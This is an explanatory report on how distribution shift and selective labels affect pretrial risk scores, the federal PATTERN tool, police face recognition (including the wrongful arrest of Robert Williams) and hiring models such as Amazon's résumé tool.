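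Some of the gap in New Mexico may come from the sample. Severson and colleagues say they excluded people who stayed in custody throughout, but one of their tables lists only 83% of the sample as released. If the study counted the other 17% as having no new arrest, the true rates among released people would be higher than reported, probably with the largest difference at the top scores.

The PSA's AUROC for predicting new crimes was 0.68 in New Mexico and 0.66 in Multnomah County. For missed hearings, it was 0.71 and 0.63. These results are modest but typical of criminal justice tools, most of which score between 0.60 and 0.70. The PSA did worse on felony cases in Multnomah County, with an AUROC of about 0.59 on both scales. Lovins and Magnuson could not determine why, though felony cases last longer, which gives people more time to miss a hearing or get arrested.

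The violence flag predicted poorly in both places. In New Mexico, 12.7% of flagged people had a new violent arrest or charge, compared with 4.7% of those without a flag, and the AUROC was 0.58. In Multnomah County, the rates were 10.1% and 5.8%, and the AUROC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. Only 485 people there had a flag, and about 49 of them had a new violent arrest, as did about 380 of the 6,592 people without one. The flag's sensitivity was therefore about 11%, compared with about 28% in New Mexico by the same calculation.

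Flagged people in both places had higher rates of violent rearrest than the 7.2% in the development data, so the original figure would have understated their risk. The comparison is again uncertain because Multnomah County used its own list of violent offences, which includes hazing and first-degree burglary.

When Multnomah County adopted the PSA in June 2023, it had decided not to show judges the flag because other jurisdictions had found it unreliable. Lovins and Magnuson found support for that decision and recommended keeping the other two scales. Severson and colleagues also recommended that New Mexico keep using the PSA, but suggested telling judges the estimated probabilities and how uncertain they are, especially for violence.

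### The developer's reply and the alternative of unaided judges

A spokesperson for Arnold Ventures told The Appeal that the PSA's "focus and functionality remain consistent" wherever a court uses it, and that officials can consider local conditions when they decide what to recommend for each score. This is a reasonable defence of the scales' ability to rank people, but officials can set sensible recommendations only if they know the local rearrest rates. DeMichele suggested that courts recalibrate the scores regularly, but said that many don't collect the data to do so and that few judges know how often defendants miss court. Cook County's court, however, said that its judges received quarterly reports on new criminal activity, including the PSA scores of the people they had released.

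Courts that gave up risk scores would have to rely on judges' own predictions, which may be worse. Lovins and Magnuson say that research shows pretrial tools are more accurate than professional judgement alone, and cite a 2025 meta-analysis of studies that compared the two directly. Severson and colleagues agree, adding that judges have the same difficulty predicting behaviour and may bring their own biases. The Champion had earlier said that research did not yet support this view, citing a study in which COMPAS, another risk tool, was no more accurate than ordinary people recruited online.

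The newer evidence supports the tools as predictors, but judges who see a score may still make poor decisions. The Champion cites early figures from Santa Cruz County, California, where judges were much more likely to override a recommendation to release someone than one to detain them. If judges elsewhere do the same, a score that is too high will often keep someone in jail, and people with low scores may be detained anyway.

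## Risk scores built on an earlier generation

Courts and prisons often keep the same risk score for ten years or more, so a score can go out of date even when it is used in the same county. The people it scores grew up later than those whose records trained it, and policing and court practices may have changed since. Researchers in Chicago measured the difference that a gap of about a decade can make.

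### Two generations in Chicago

*Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* (Montana, Nagin and colleagues, 2023) uses data on 1,057 people who grew up in a representative sample of Chicago neighbourhoods. The older group were born between 1979 and 1988, and the younger group in the mid-1990s. The researchers matched details from interviews about their childhoods to Illinois arrest records up to 2020. They trained models on the older group to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the same models to the younger group.

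The simplest model used six risk factors that criminologists have long associated with crime: sex, race, self-control in adolescence, family poverty, and the caregiver's marital status and immigrant generation. Another used 35 factors, including neighbourhood crime rates.

| | Six factors | 35 factors |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, older group | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| AUROC, younger group | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Calibration slope, older group | 0.97 | 0.99 |
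| Calibration slope, younger group | 0.53 | 0.64 |

To find the calibration slope, the researchers plotted each person's outcome (1 for an arrest, 0 for none) against the predicted risk and fitted a straight line through zero. The line says that

actual arrest rate = slope × predicted risk

A slope of 1 means that predictions match outcomes on average. With a slope of 0.53, about 21% of people with a predicted risk of 40% were arrested. The prediction was 1 / 0.53 = 1.89 times the actual rate, or 89% too high. The model with 35 factors had a slope of 0.64, so its predictions were 56% too high (1 / 0.64 = 1.56). Two other methods, including random forests, which combine many decision trees, gave similar results.

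The models also often differed on which people were most at risk. Montana and colleagues ranked people in the younger group by risk twice, once with a model trained on the older group and once with a model trained on the younger group. On average, only 53% of the people in the highest-risk quarter of one ranking were also in that quarter of the other. The overlap ranged from 44% to 64%, depending on the method and risk factors. Two random rankings would overlap by 25% on average.

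For comparison, different models trained on the older group overlapped by 65% to 98% when they ranked that group. This comparison probably makes the generational change look larger than it was, because those models were all trained on the same people. Two models trained on separate small samples would rank people somewhat differently even if nothing had changed.

Overprediction appeared in every racial group. In the younger group, the six-factor model's predictions were too high by about 67% for Black people (a slope of 0.60), 104% for Latinos (0.49) and 122% for white people and others, who were mostly Asian (0.45). In the older group, all three slopes were between 0.95 and 1. Montana and colleagues conclude that this error is separate from racial bias because it occurred within each group. They add that it could still worsen racial inequality if inflated scores lead courts to deny bail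 or impose longer sentences.

### Why subtracting a constant does not repair the score

A pure label shift would be simple to repair, because it multiplies everyone's odds by the same number. In logistic regression, that changes only the intercept, the constant that the model adds to each person's weighted risk factors.

When the researchers trained the six-factor model separately on each group, the intercept fell from −0.77 to −1.70. For someone whose other terms are all zero, this lowers the predicted risk from 32% to about 15%. Some of the weights, which raise the predicted risk if positive and lower it if negative, also changed.

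| Risk factor | Weight, older group | Weight, younger group | Statistically significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 0.65 | 0.62 | No |
| Low self-control | 0.30 | 0.33 | No |
| Single caregiver | 0.16 | 0.68 | Yes |
| First-generation immigrant caregiver | −0.50 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Family poverty | 0.21 | −0.11 | Borderline |

After accounting for the other factors, having an immigrant caregiver was associated with a lower risk of arrest in the older group and a higher risk in the younger one. Lowering everyone's score would not change the weight learned from the older group, so the model would still predict a lower risk for people with an immigrant caregiver.

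Adjusting old predictions by a constant can leave them badly wrong, as a made-up example shows. Suppose half of each generation has some risk factor. In the older generation, 20% of people with the factor and 40% of those without it are arrested, an average of 30%. In the younger generation, the rates are 20% and 10%, an average of 15%. Subtracting 15 percentage points from the old predictions gives 5% for people with the factor and 25% for those without it. The average is now correct, but both predictions are wrong and the lower-risk group has the higher score. Halving the old predictions gives 10% and 20%, which still ranks the groups in the wrong order.

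The Chicago data therefore show concept shift as well as a lower base rate. Different weights changed depending on what else was in the model, so the table is better evidence that the links between the factors and arrest were unstable than that any one factor had become a cause of arrest.

Part of the explanation is that arrests for major types of crime in Chicago fell by at least two thirds from the 1990s until recently. Montana and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of the same data that attributed the differences between generations about equally to changes in criminal behaviour and in policing. The results stayed almost the same after leaving out drug arrests, over which police have a lot of discretion, and after adding census data on the neighbourhoods where people lived at ages 9, 13 and 17. Many of the declines in arrests have since stopped or reversed, so a model trained on the younger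 group might underpredict arrests in the next generation.

### How far the result applies to real scores

No court or prison used these models. The models predict arrest among young people in general, while courts and prisons score people already arrested or convicted. The tools courts and prisons use also tend to rely heavily on criminal records and to predict less than seven years ahead.

To make their models more realistic, the researchers added arrests at age 17 or 18 and predicted arrests from 19 to 24. The slopes for the younger group rose to 0.60 and 0.74, but the predictions were still 67% and 35% too high. Using arrests from 17 to 21 to predict arrests from 22 to 24 gave similar results. The models also overpredicted among people with very low self-control. Including criminal records therefore probably reduces the overprediction without removing it. But Montana and colleagues say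 that researchers still need to repeat the analysis on people already in the criminal justice system, and the 89% is not an estimate of the error in any score a judge uses.

They recommend updating risk scores often rather than abandoning them, since a judge's sense of who is dangerous may also be based on an earlier generation. They also suggest giving recent cases more weight in training and adding measures of the social changes that affect a whole generation, though nobody has yet shown which measures would work.

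### Predictions that outlive a reform

A court reform can make a risk score out of date much faster than generational change can. In *Danger Ahead*, a 2018 article on bail reform, Koepke and Robinson call forecasts based on how courts worked before a reform "zombie predictions."

Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants with a certain record used to miss a hearing. The county starts sending text reminders, and the number falls to 18. A score trained on the earlier cases still puts their risk at 30%. If the county recommends detention or an ankle monitor for anyone above 25%, it will keep recommending them for people whose risk is now 18%. Judges who follow the score will release fewer people than they could. Because of selective labels, the county can't detect the mistake from its records of the people it detains, since they had no chance to miss a hearing.

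Koepke and Robinson illustrate this with an imaginary county called Springfield, which adopts a risk tool along with text reminders, drug counselling and GPS monitors. The tool's developers used records from other places, many of which had more crime and offered defendants little help. Two years later, Springfield's jail population is unchanged and its use of GPS monitors has risen sharply. Koepke and Robinson blame both the inflated scores and the county's rules for turning scores into recommendations, which call for detention more often than residents had hoped.

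Koepke and Robinson expect outdated data to make many tools systematically overestimate risk. That is plausible where a reform helps defendants return to court or avoid arrest, but other changes can make tools underestimate risk. A county that starts releasing people it would once have jailed may see more missed hearings, and a rise in crime may bring more arrests. Even in the Springfield story, missed hearings increase slightly after the reforms. The Public Safety Assessment's overestimates at its highest scores fit Koepke and Robinson's argument, but differences between places could also explain them. Koepke and Robinson described the early evidence as sparse.

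New York City's Criminal Justice Agency developed a tool in 2003 to predict which defendants would miss court, and used it without an update until 2020, according to Montana and colleagues. A 20-year-old defendant in 2019 was about four years old when the agency built it. Its predictions would not have reflected any later change in how New Yorkers responded to court dates. Montana and colleagues say that gaps of ten or even more than 15 years between updates are common. They do not report the New York tool's accuracy, and its age alone does not show that it overestimated risk or kept anyone in jail.

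### A score with a yearly check

The US Department of Justice has to check its risk score for federal prisoners much more often. The First Step Act of 2018 requires it to validate the score, called PATTERN, every year and publish the results. PATTERN predicts whether a prisoner will be arrested again or return to federal prison within three years of release. It has separate versions for men and women and for general and violent reoffending. Its inputs include age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and completed programmes.

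PATTERN affects how soon people can leave prison. Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit for every 30 days in which they meet the programme's conditions, and those who stay at minimum or low risk earn 15, a difference of about two months of credit per year. According to GAO's *Federal Prisons* (2026), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, people at medium or high risk must also petition the warden before they can use their credits to leave early.

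The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) tested PATTERN on 40,293 people who left prison between October 2018 and September 2019. The AUROC for three-year outcomes was 0.78 for general reoffending among both men and women, and for violent reoffending it was 0.77 among men and 0.75 among women. These figures are close to the 0.77 to 0.79 that an earlier version achieved on people released in 2014 and 2015. PATTERN has therefore continued to rank prisoners by risk about as well as before, even though its developers trained it on people released between 2009 and 2013.

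However, reoffending rates differ between racial groups with the same score. The researchers compared people from each group with white people of the same sex who had the same PATTERN score. The table shows the difference in general reoffending, in percentage points, from the 2024 results and from the National Institute of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021). A negative number means the group reoffended less than white people with the same score, so PATTERN overpredicted the group's risk relative to that of white people. The years are fiscal years, which begin in October.

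| | Released 2014–15 | Released 2016 | Released 2017 | Released 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | −0.5 (not significant) | −2.1 | −3.0 | −6.6 |
| Black women | −5.8 | −7.1 | −6.4 | −7.9 |
| Hispanic men | −2.1 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −4.3 |
| Hispanic women | −5.8 | −5.3 | −4.4 | −4.4 |
| Native American men | +13.7 | +15.3 | +14.1 | +12.5 |
| Native American women | +12.2 | +11.8 | +13.0 | +11.1 |
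| Asian men | −7.4 | −8.3 | −7.7 | −9.3 |

These averages can understate the error at the cutoffs between risk levels, where it matters most. Among women released in 2014 and 2015 who scored 35, then the lowest score for medium risk, about 54% of white women reoffended, compared with about 44% of Black women. For Native Americans, the error is in the opposite direction, and PATTERN underestimates their risk. Among Native American men in the 2019 group whom it rated minimum or low risk, 53% reoffended, compared with 27% of all men at those levels.

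The violence scores show a different pattern. Black men were about five percentage points more likely to be arrested for a new violent offense than white men with the same violence score, both in 2014–15 and in 2019.

### Which of PATTERN's gaps are shift

Most of these gaps were present when the developers first tested the tool, so distribution shift did not create them. The 2024 report says that overprediction for Black women already existed in PATTERN's training data. Of the 7.9-point gap for Black women released in 2019, only about two points appeared after the first test. The gaps for Native Americans have narrowed slightly since then. The developers could have found these subgroup calibration failures before the tool scored any prisoners.

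The gap for Black men, by contrast, grew from half a point in the first test, or one point in the data for an earlier version of the tool, to 6.6 points within about five years. That looks like concept shift, because the same score came to mean something different for Black men than for white men. The National Institute of Justice suggests that changing arrest rates in different groups may have contributed. The pandemic may also have affected policing during the follow-up period for people released in 2019, but the gap had begun to grow earlier.

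"Overprediction" here is relative to white men, so the change doesn't necessarily mean that scores became too high for Black men. Between men released in 2014–15 and those released in 2017, the share of medium- or high-risk men who reoffended rose from 66% to 69% among white men and fell from 68% to 67% among Black men. At least in those years, much of the change at the higher risk levels came from white men reoffending more often.

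PATTERN could not have caused the growing gap, because prisons only began using it in January 2020. Everyone in these tests had already left prison, and the researchers calculated their scores afterwards, so nobody in the tests lost time credits because of a wrong score. Prisoners assessed since then could have, but the reports don't estimate how many.

The results also don't show whether PATTERN has the problem found in Chicago, because the 2024 report breaks them down by sex and race but not by year of birth. A man under 26 gets 35 points for his age alone, and medium risk for general reoffending starts at 40. If younger generations have fewer arrests at the same age, as in Chicago, those 35 points could be too many.

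Some errors had nothing to do with distribution shift. The first annual review found mistakes in how the developers had coded their data. In a trial on people in prison in November 2020, correcting these mistakes moved 10.9% of men and 9.8% of women to a different risk level. Staff were also scoring prisoners by hand, and for more than 20% of prisoners the recorded level differed from the one a computer calculated.

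### What the yearly checks changed

The Justice Department rebuilt the tool because of the coding errors and adopted the new version, 1.3, in 2022. Racial gaps remained, so the department also changed the cutoff scores for the general reoffending risk levels to reduce the gaps' effect. For women, medium risk now starts at 39 instead of 35.

Among Black men who did not reoffend, the share PATTERN rated medium or high risk fell from 50% of those released in 2017 to 41% of those released in 2019. Among white men it fell from 24% to 19%. The new thresholds probably explain most of these drops. The tradeoff was that PATTERN rated more of the men who did reoffend as minimum or low risk. That share rose from 14% to 23% for Black men and from 28% to 37% for white men. Moving the thresholds changes who earns extra credit, but the same score still corresponds to different risks of reoffending in different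 groups.

The August 2024 report was still the latest revalidation in January 2026, according to GAO and the Federal Bureau of Prisons' list of official publications, *AG Reports on FSA*. GAO reports no resulting change to the tool, and version 1.3 was still in use. Officials said researchers had not found an ideal solution and were still working on ways to reduce the bias.

Predicting new convictions instead of arrests might narrow the gaps if some of them come from differences in policing. The Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley in 2023 to collect the necessary data, but it was still unclear in the 2024 report when the data would be ready. The next revalidation was supposed to cover people released between October 2019 and September 2020, the first group to include prisoners who had PATTERN scores before they left.

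## Face recognition on surveillance images and wrongful arrests

Unlike the risk scores that courts and prisons use after an arrest, face recognition can lead police to arrest the wrong person. Investigators take a still from a security camera and search for similar faces among mugshots and driver's licence photos. The best-documented error is the arrest of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police jailed in January 2020 for a theft he did not commit. His lawsuit produced sworn testimony and an expert report that show how the mistake happened, from the camera image to his jailing.

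### How a face search works

The expert was Michael King, a biometrics researcher hired by Williams's lawyers. King (2023), in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King*, explains that the software first finds the face in the picture police submit, called the probe image. It then resizes the face and converts it into a template, a vector (list of numbers) describing its features. In recent systems, a neural network creates the template. It is trained to produce similar vectors for photos of the same person and dissimilar vectors for photos of different people.

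The software then compares the probe's vector with the stored vector of every photo in the database. Each developer has its own formula for similarity, but a common one is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A higher score means more similar faces, but it is not the probability that they belong to the same person.

Some systems show only photos that score above a threshold, while others show a fixed number of photos, however low their scores. The Michigan State Police, who ran the search in Williams's case, used two algorithms that each returned either 243 photos or none. If the person in the probe image isn't in the database, every photo on such a list shows the wrong person. Even if the list includes him, up to 242 of the 243 photos can show someone else.

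Searching a larger database also produces more false matches. Suppose one stranger's photo in a million would score above some threshold. A phone that compares a face with one stored face would almost never accept a stranger, but a search of Michigan's 49 million photos would return about 49 strangers.

### Clean portraits and camera stills

The number of pixels between the centres of the eyes is one measure of how much detail a face image contains. King compared the still from Williams's case with the images in a 2019 test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

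| Images | Pixels between the eyes |
|---|---|
| NIST mugshots (average) | 113 |
| NIST visa photos (averages of two sets) | 69 and 61 |
| NIST webcam pictures (average) | 38 |
| Still from the Detroit theft | about 17 to 20 |

Vendors had told King that some systems work reliably at 35 pixels if the lighting and angle are nearly ideal, but that false matches become much more likely below that. He knew of no large-scale test at 17 to 20 pixels.

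The face in the still measured about 43 by 44 pixels, or 1,892 in total. Most of the best freely available networks are built for images of 112 by 112, or 12,544. Using one would mean enlarging the face to more than six times as many pixels, with the new ones estimated from their neighbours. King thinks commercial systems accept somewhat smaller images, though still larger than this one.

Security cameras also tend to film people from above, in poor light, and video compression discards fine detail. Hats and shadows hide features, and King says such problems do more damage when they occur together. As detail is lost, the score for a true match falls towards the scores of strangers, so the right person can drop down the list of matches or off it.

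This is a covariate shift, because the images change while the identity of the person in them does not. More training on dark, blurry stills might help a system handle shadows better or reject unusable images, but it could not restore details that the camera never recorded.

### What the accuracy figures cover

According to King, the best algorithms in NIST's tests had reached 99.99% accuracy by 2023 under ideal conditions on a database of 12 million mugshots. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) also describes near-perfect accuracy when both images are of high quality, but notes that police often use images from surveillance video. Cuellar, To and Mehrotra point out in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) that most evaluations use better images than police often have.

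*First Amended Complaint* (2023), filed by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, cites a 2017 NIST report in which algorithms were far more accurate at well-lit places where people face forward, such as airport boarding gates, than at sporting events. The complaint also quotes James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, who said that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used it alone. His figure was an untested estimate, but it doesn't contradict NIST's 99.99%, which comes from much cleaner images.

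Error rates also differ between demographic groups. NIST reported in 2019 that false positive rates, which measure how often a system matches two different people, often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rates were highest for West African, East African and East Asian people and lowest for Eastern Europeans. King's research found that pairs of photos of Black Americans got higher similarity scores than pairs of photos of white Americans, even when the two photos showed different people. The ACLU partly blames training data made up mostly of white faces, which would make the disparity another effect of distribution shift. King's team found that skin tone played a role but could not establish the full cause.

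NIST's ratios don't directly measure the extra risk in a search like Michigan's, which returns 243 photos regardless of the person's race. They also came from high-quality photographs, not surveillance video. In a study the complaint cites, differences between groups grew as the comparisons became harder, so those differences may be larger on low-quality surveillance stills.

### The search that found Robert Williams

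In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap took five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The security video showed his face from above, partly in shadow. Five months later, Detroit police sent three stills to the state police, where Jennifer Coulson chose one, cropped out the other people and ran a face recognition search on it.

In the *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023), Coulson testified that both of Michigan's algorithms returned 243 photos, while an FBI system returned none. An old driver's licence photo of Williams was ninth on one Michigan list. He did not appear on the other, and Coulson said she did nothing with that information.

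The examiner compared facial features by eye and ignored the similarity scores. She rated the image "poor" in her notes and recorded that the cap hid the hairline, forehead and eyebrows. She still judged the eyes, nose, mouth, cheeks and facial hair to be consistent with Williams's. Her reviewer received only the two photographs, without the rest of the lists, and approved the lead four minutes later.

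The database also contained a newer licence photo of Williams, which appeared on neither list. King considers this an obvious warning sign. The algorithm that ranked the old photo ninth rated at least 243 photos as more similar to the thief than the newer one. This is better evidence against the match than Williams's absence from the second list, because that list came from an algorithm dating from about 2011, which King doubts could handle such a poor image at all.

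### From a lead to a jail cell

Coulson's report warned in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and not grounds for arrest. According to the ACLU's complaint, the rest of the investigation was mainly a photo line-up. A salesperson had spoken to the thief face to face, but Shinola did not want to make its employees appear in court. Detective Donald Bussa instead showed six photos to a security contractor who had only watched the video. Another detective had told her that face recognition had already found a match. She held a still from the video while she looked at the photos, and she chose Williams.

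Bussa wrote in the warrant request that face recognition "came back with a hit". According to the complaint, the request omitted that the contractor had never seen the thief in person and that the hit was on an expired licence. A magistrate approved the warrant.

Officers arrested Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and daughters, aged five and two. He spent about 30 hours in custody and slept on concrete. When officers showed him the still, he held it up to his face, and they realised he was not the thief. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks after the arrest. According to the complaint, he was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, and he was later diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder.

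### How much the image explains

The evidence is strong for two parts of the attribution test, that the data differed and that people were harmed. The remaining question is whether the poor image caused the wrong match.

A clear portrait of the thief might have changed the search results. Coulson testified that when the probe image is good, the right person is usually among the first 25 results. But nobody knows whether the thief was in the database. If he was not, even a perfect portrait would have produced a list of innocent people because of the system's settings, not distribution shift. A clear portrait would still have made it easier for Coulson to rule Williams out, since poor images hamper people as well as software.

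The image mismatch therefore probably helped make Williams a suspect, but it doesn't explain why police arrested him. The still was good enough for officers to see their mistake once they compared it with him in person. They could also have checked where he was during the theft. Craig called the investigation "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work". But the harm still depended on the face recognition search, because nothing else connected Williams to the store.

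### Why a line-up can repeat the software's mistake

The line-up was not independent confirmation of the match. *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) makes this argument about Porcha Woodruff, another Detroit resident arrested after a false match, although in her case an eyewitness had picked her photo. The algorithm had selected Woodruff because she resembled the suspect, while an officer had chosen the other five photos by hand. The witness was therefore likely to pick the closest lookalike, whether or not she was guilty.

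A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose 10% of face recognition leads are correct, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 80% of the time. In a fair line-up, they pick an innocent suspect 5% of the time. The chance that a suspect they pick is guilty is then

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 64%

If witnesses pick an innocent close lookalike 60% of the time, a suspect they pick has only a 13% chance of being guilty, barely higher than before the line-up. This would be a problem even with a clear probe image, because a better search can find a closer lookalike.

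### Detroit's new rules

Williams and the city settled in June 2024. Detroit paid him $300,000, as White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, reports. The city admitted no liability, but the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024) commits its police to new rules, which the court can enforce for four years:

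- Police may run a search only when investigating homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must approve a lead. The paperwork must describe any flaws in the probe image and list other database photos of the same person.
- Police need independent evidence against a suspect before holding a photo line-up. Only people who saw the culprit in person can take part, and the officer showing the photos must not know who the suspect is.
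- A lead and a line-up identification are not enough for an arrest, even together.

The department also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed face recognition leads between 2017 and 2023.

Any of the rules about crimes, line-ups and arrests would probably have protected Williams. The rule on image quality is weaker. It requires examiners to reject unsuitable images, but Coulson testified that she had considered the Shinola image suitable. King recommends filtering images automatically by measures such as resolution and brightness.

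### Later arrests

King counted five documented wrongful arrests in the United States in 2023, all of Black men. By June 2026 the number of known cases had reached 15, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The true number may be higher, because police often don't tell defendants that they used face recognition. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the count without knowing how many searches police run and how many leads are wrong.

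The man in the ACLU's announcement is Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida. Police connected him to an incident at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) describes a low-quality probe image and a line-up shown to someone who had not seen the crime, much as in Detroit. Dillon lived five hours away, but police also allegedly left out of their warrant application that the suspect was a regular customer. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks.

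Angela Lipps was in jail for much longer. US marshals arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. Her complaint alleges that police treated the match alone as sufficient grounds for arrest, according to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026). Police deny wrongdoing, according to *Facial Recognition False Arrest* (2026), an article by the face recognition vendor CaraComp.

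### The police case and the critics' answer

Police value face recognition because it can produce a lead when they have none. Even King, who testified for Williams, calls it a very powerful tool, since no person could look through 49 million photos. Police leaders also generally agree that a match alone does not justify an arrest. Jacksonville's sheriff, whose office Dillon is suing, once said of a detective who has only a match, "I would probably kick you out of my office" (Kiowa County Press, *Law enforcement relied too heavily on AI, falsely arrested a suspect*).

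The ACLU responds that the technology is inherently unreliable and that investigators rely on it despite the warnings. The first claim is too broad, because the best algorithms match clean portraits well, but it is fair for a search that uses a dark still of someone who may not be in the database. The court cases give more support to the second claim. In ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, an ACLU lawyer adds that people charged after a match and a line-up often face significant pressure to plead guilty, so some errors may never be discovered.

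In November 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for check fraud after a false face recognition match. The judge ruled that police cannot arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Osorio's complaint says that the detective's department already had a policy against using a match alone to establish a suspect's identity.

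## Hiring models and applicants unlike past hires

A job applicant whom software ranks too low may never learn of the mistake, unlike someone wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. The applicant gets a form email or no reply, and usually can't tell whether a model scored the application. The employer doesn't notice the mistake either, because it never sees how the people it rejected would have performed.

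### What a hiring model can learn from

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 firm for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants after reading their applications, and the firm hired about one in ten of those interviewed, or roughly 500 people in just over three years. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants but less than 5% of hires, so a model trained on this firm's records would have fewer than 30 successful Black or Hispanic applicants to learn from.

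The developer must also choose what the model predicts. Some tools predict whether a recruiter would have granted an interview, which teaches them to copy the recruiter. Others predict who gets hired but count everyone the firm never interviewed as a failure, which assumes the recruiter was right to reject them. Li and colleagues avoided both problems by training only on people the firm had interviewed. But a model built this way learns from about 5% of applicants and then has to score all of them.

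This selective labels problem creates a distribution shift even if the applicants never change. The mix of people in the records differs from the mix who apply, which is covariate shift. There may also be concept shift, for example if recruiters interview theatre graduates only when something outside the database impresses them. The few theatre graduates in the records will then have done better than a typical theatre graduate would, and the model will overrate the others. This was probably a small problem at the firm in the study, where recruiters never met applicants and saw little beyond the fields the model also used.

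Companies such as Microsoft and JP Morgan Chase offer scholarships and internships to attract people from groups they have seldom hired. The better these programmes work, the less applicants resemble the past hires in company records.

### Amazon's résumé tool

The Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) made public the best-known failure of a hiring model. Its sources were five anonymous people familiar with the project. Amazon set up a team in Edinburgh in 2014 to build software that would rate candidates from one to five stars. The team trained 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. The résumés covered ten years, and most came from men.

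By 2015, the company had realised that its ratings of applicants for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave little weight to common programming skills but favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured".

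Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had found, but they might still have sorted women from men in other ways. The models also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs. Their results were close to random, so Amazon shut the project down, and it had disbanded the team by early 2017.

A shortage of women in the records is not enough to explain the penalty, although this case is often used as an example of unrepresentative training data. Suppose 900 men and 100 women apply and the company hires 10% of each. The word "women's" doesn't predict rejection, so a model trained to distinguish successful from unsuccessful applicants should not learn to penalize it. The word would get a negative weight if the company had hired women at a lower rate. It could also lose points if the models scored résumés by their similarity to those in the training data, where the word was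 rare. ACLU lawyer Rachel Goodman describes this second mechanism in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, writing that such a tool is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the demographics of the existing workforce. Dastin doesn't report what outcome the models predicted, so it is unclear from his article which of these happened.

Under either explanation, the models would have penalised the same women if Amazon had run them on the ten years of applicants they were trained on, so the penalty came mostly from copying a biased or lopsided record. Distribution shift may have made it worse if more women were applying by 2015, but nothing in Dastin's report shows that. The nearly random recommendations suggest the models were also poor at the task, and Dastin's sources blamed problems with the underlying data.

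It is also unclear whether anyone missed out on a job because of the tool. Amazon said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". The anonymous sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations but never relied solely on them, and Amazon did not dispute that they had looked. A recruiter who sees a one-star rating may well read the résumé less carefully, but nobody has identified an applicant who was rejected as a result.

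### A model that tries unfamiliar candidates

Li and colleagues tested whether a different model design could perform better when trained on a narrow range of past applicants. They trained a model on the firm's interviews from 2016 and 2017, then simulated whom it would have chosen to interview from the 39,947 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. The standard version predicts each applicant's chance of getting and accepting an offer if interviewed, and picks those with the highest chance. Its initial AUROC was 0.64.

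Many firms train such a model once and keep using it. The researchers improved on this practice by retraining theirs after every 100 applicants, although they also tested a version that never changed, according to MIT Sloan. Even the retrained version learned only about the kinds of people it selected. If it gave theatre graduates low scores, the firm would interview none of them and never find out whether the scores were wrong.

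The alternative adds a bonus for unfamiliarity:

score = predicted chance of hiring + α · B

B measures how far an applicant's characteristics are from the average in the training data, and it counts a difference for more if that characteristic has varied little there. The researchers set α to 1.96, so the score is roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval for the applicant's chance of hiring. With a single yes-or-no characteristic, the bonus works out as

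B = |x − x̄| / √(n · x̄ · (1 − x̄))

where n is the number of people in the training data, x̄ is the share of them with the characteristic, and x is 1 for an applicant who has it and 0 for one who doesn't. If 5% of 1,000 past interviewees had it, an applicant who has it gets a bonus of 1.96 × 0.95 / 6.9, or 27 percentage points. Someone without it gets about one point. With 10,000 past interviewees, the larger bonus would shrink to nine points. The model therefore takes chances on unusual people while it knows little about them, and stops if they don't work out.

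| | Recruiters | Standard model | Exploring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and Hispanic share of interviews | 9.4% | 4.2% | 24.3% |
| Interviewed applicants hired | 10% | 32% | 27% |

The recruiters gave 214 of the 2,275 interview slots to Black and Hispanic applicants. The standard model would have given them roughly 96 of the same slots, and the exploring model 553. Both models chose more women than the recruiters did. Even when the researchers hid race, ethnicity and gender from the exploring model, it picked more Black, Hispanic and female applicants than the recruiters did.

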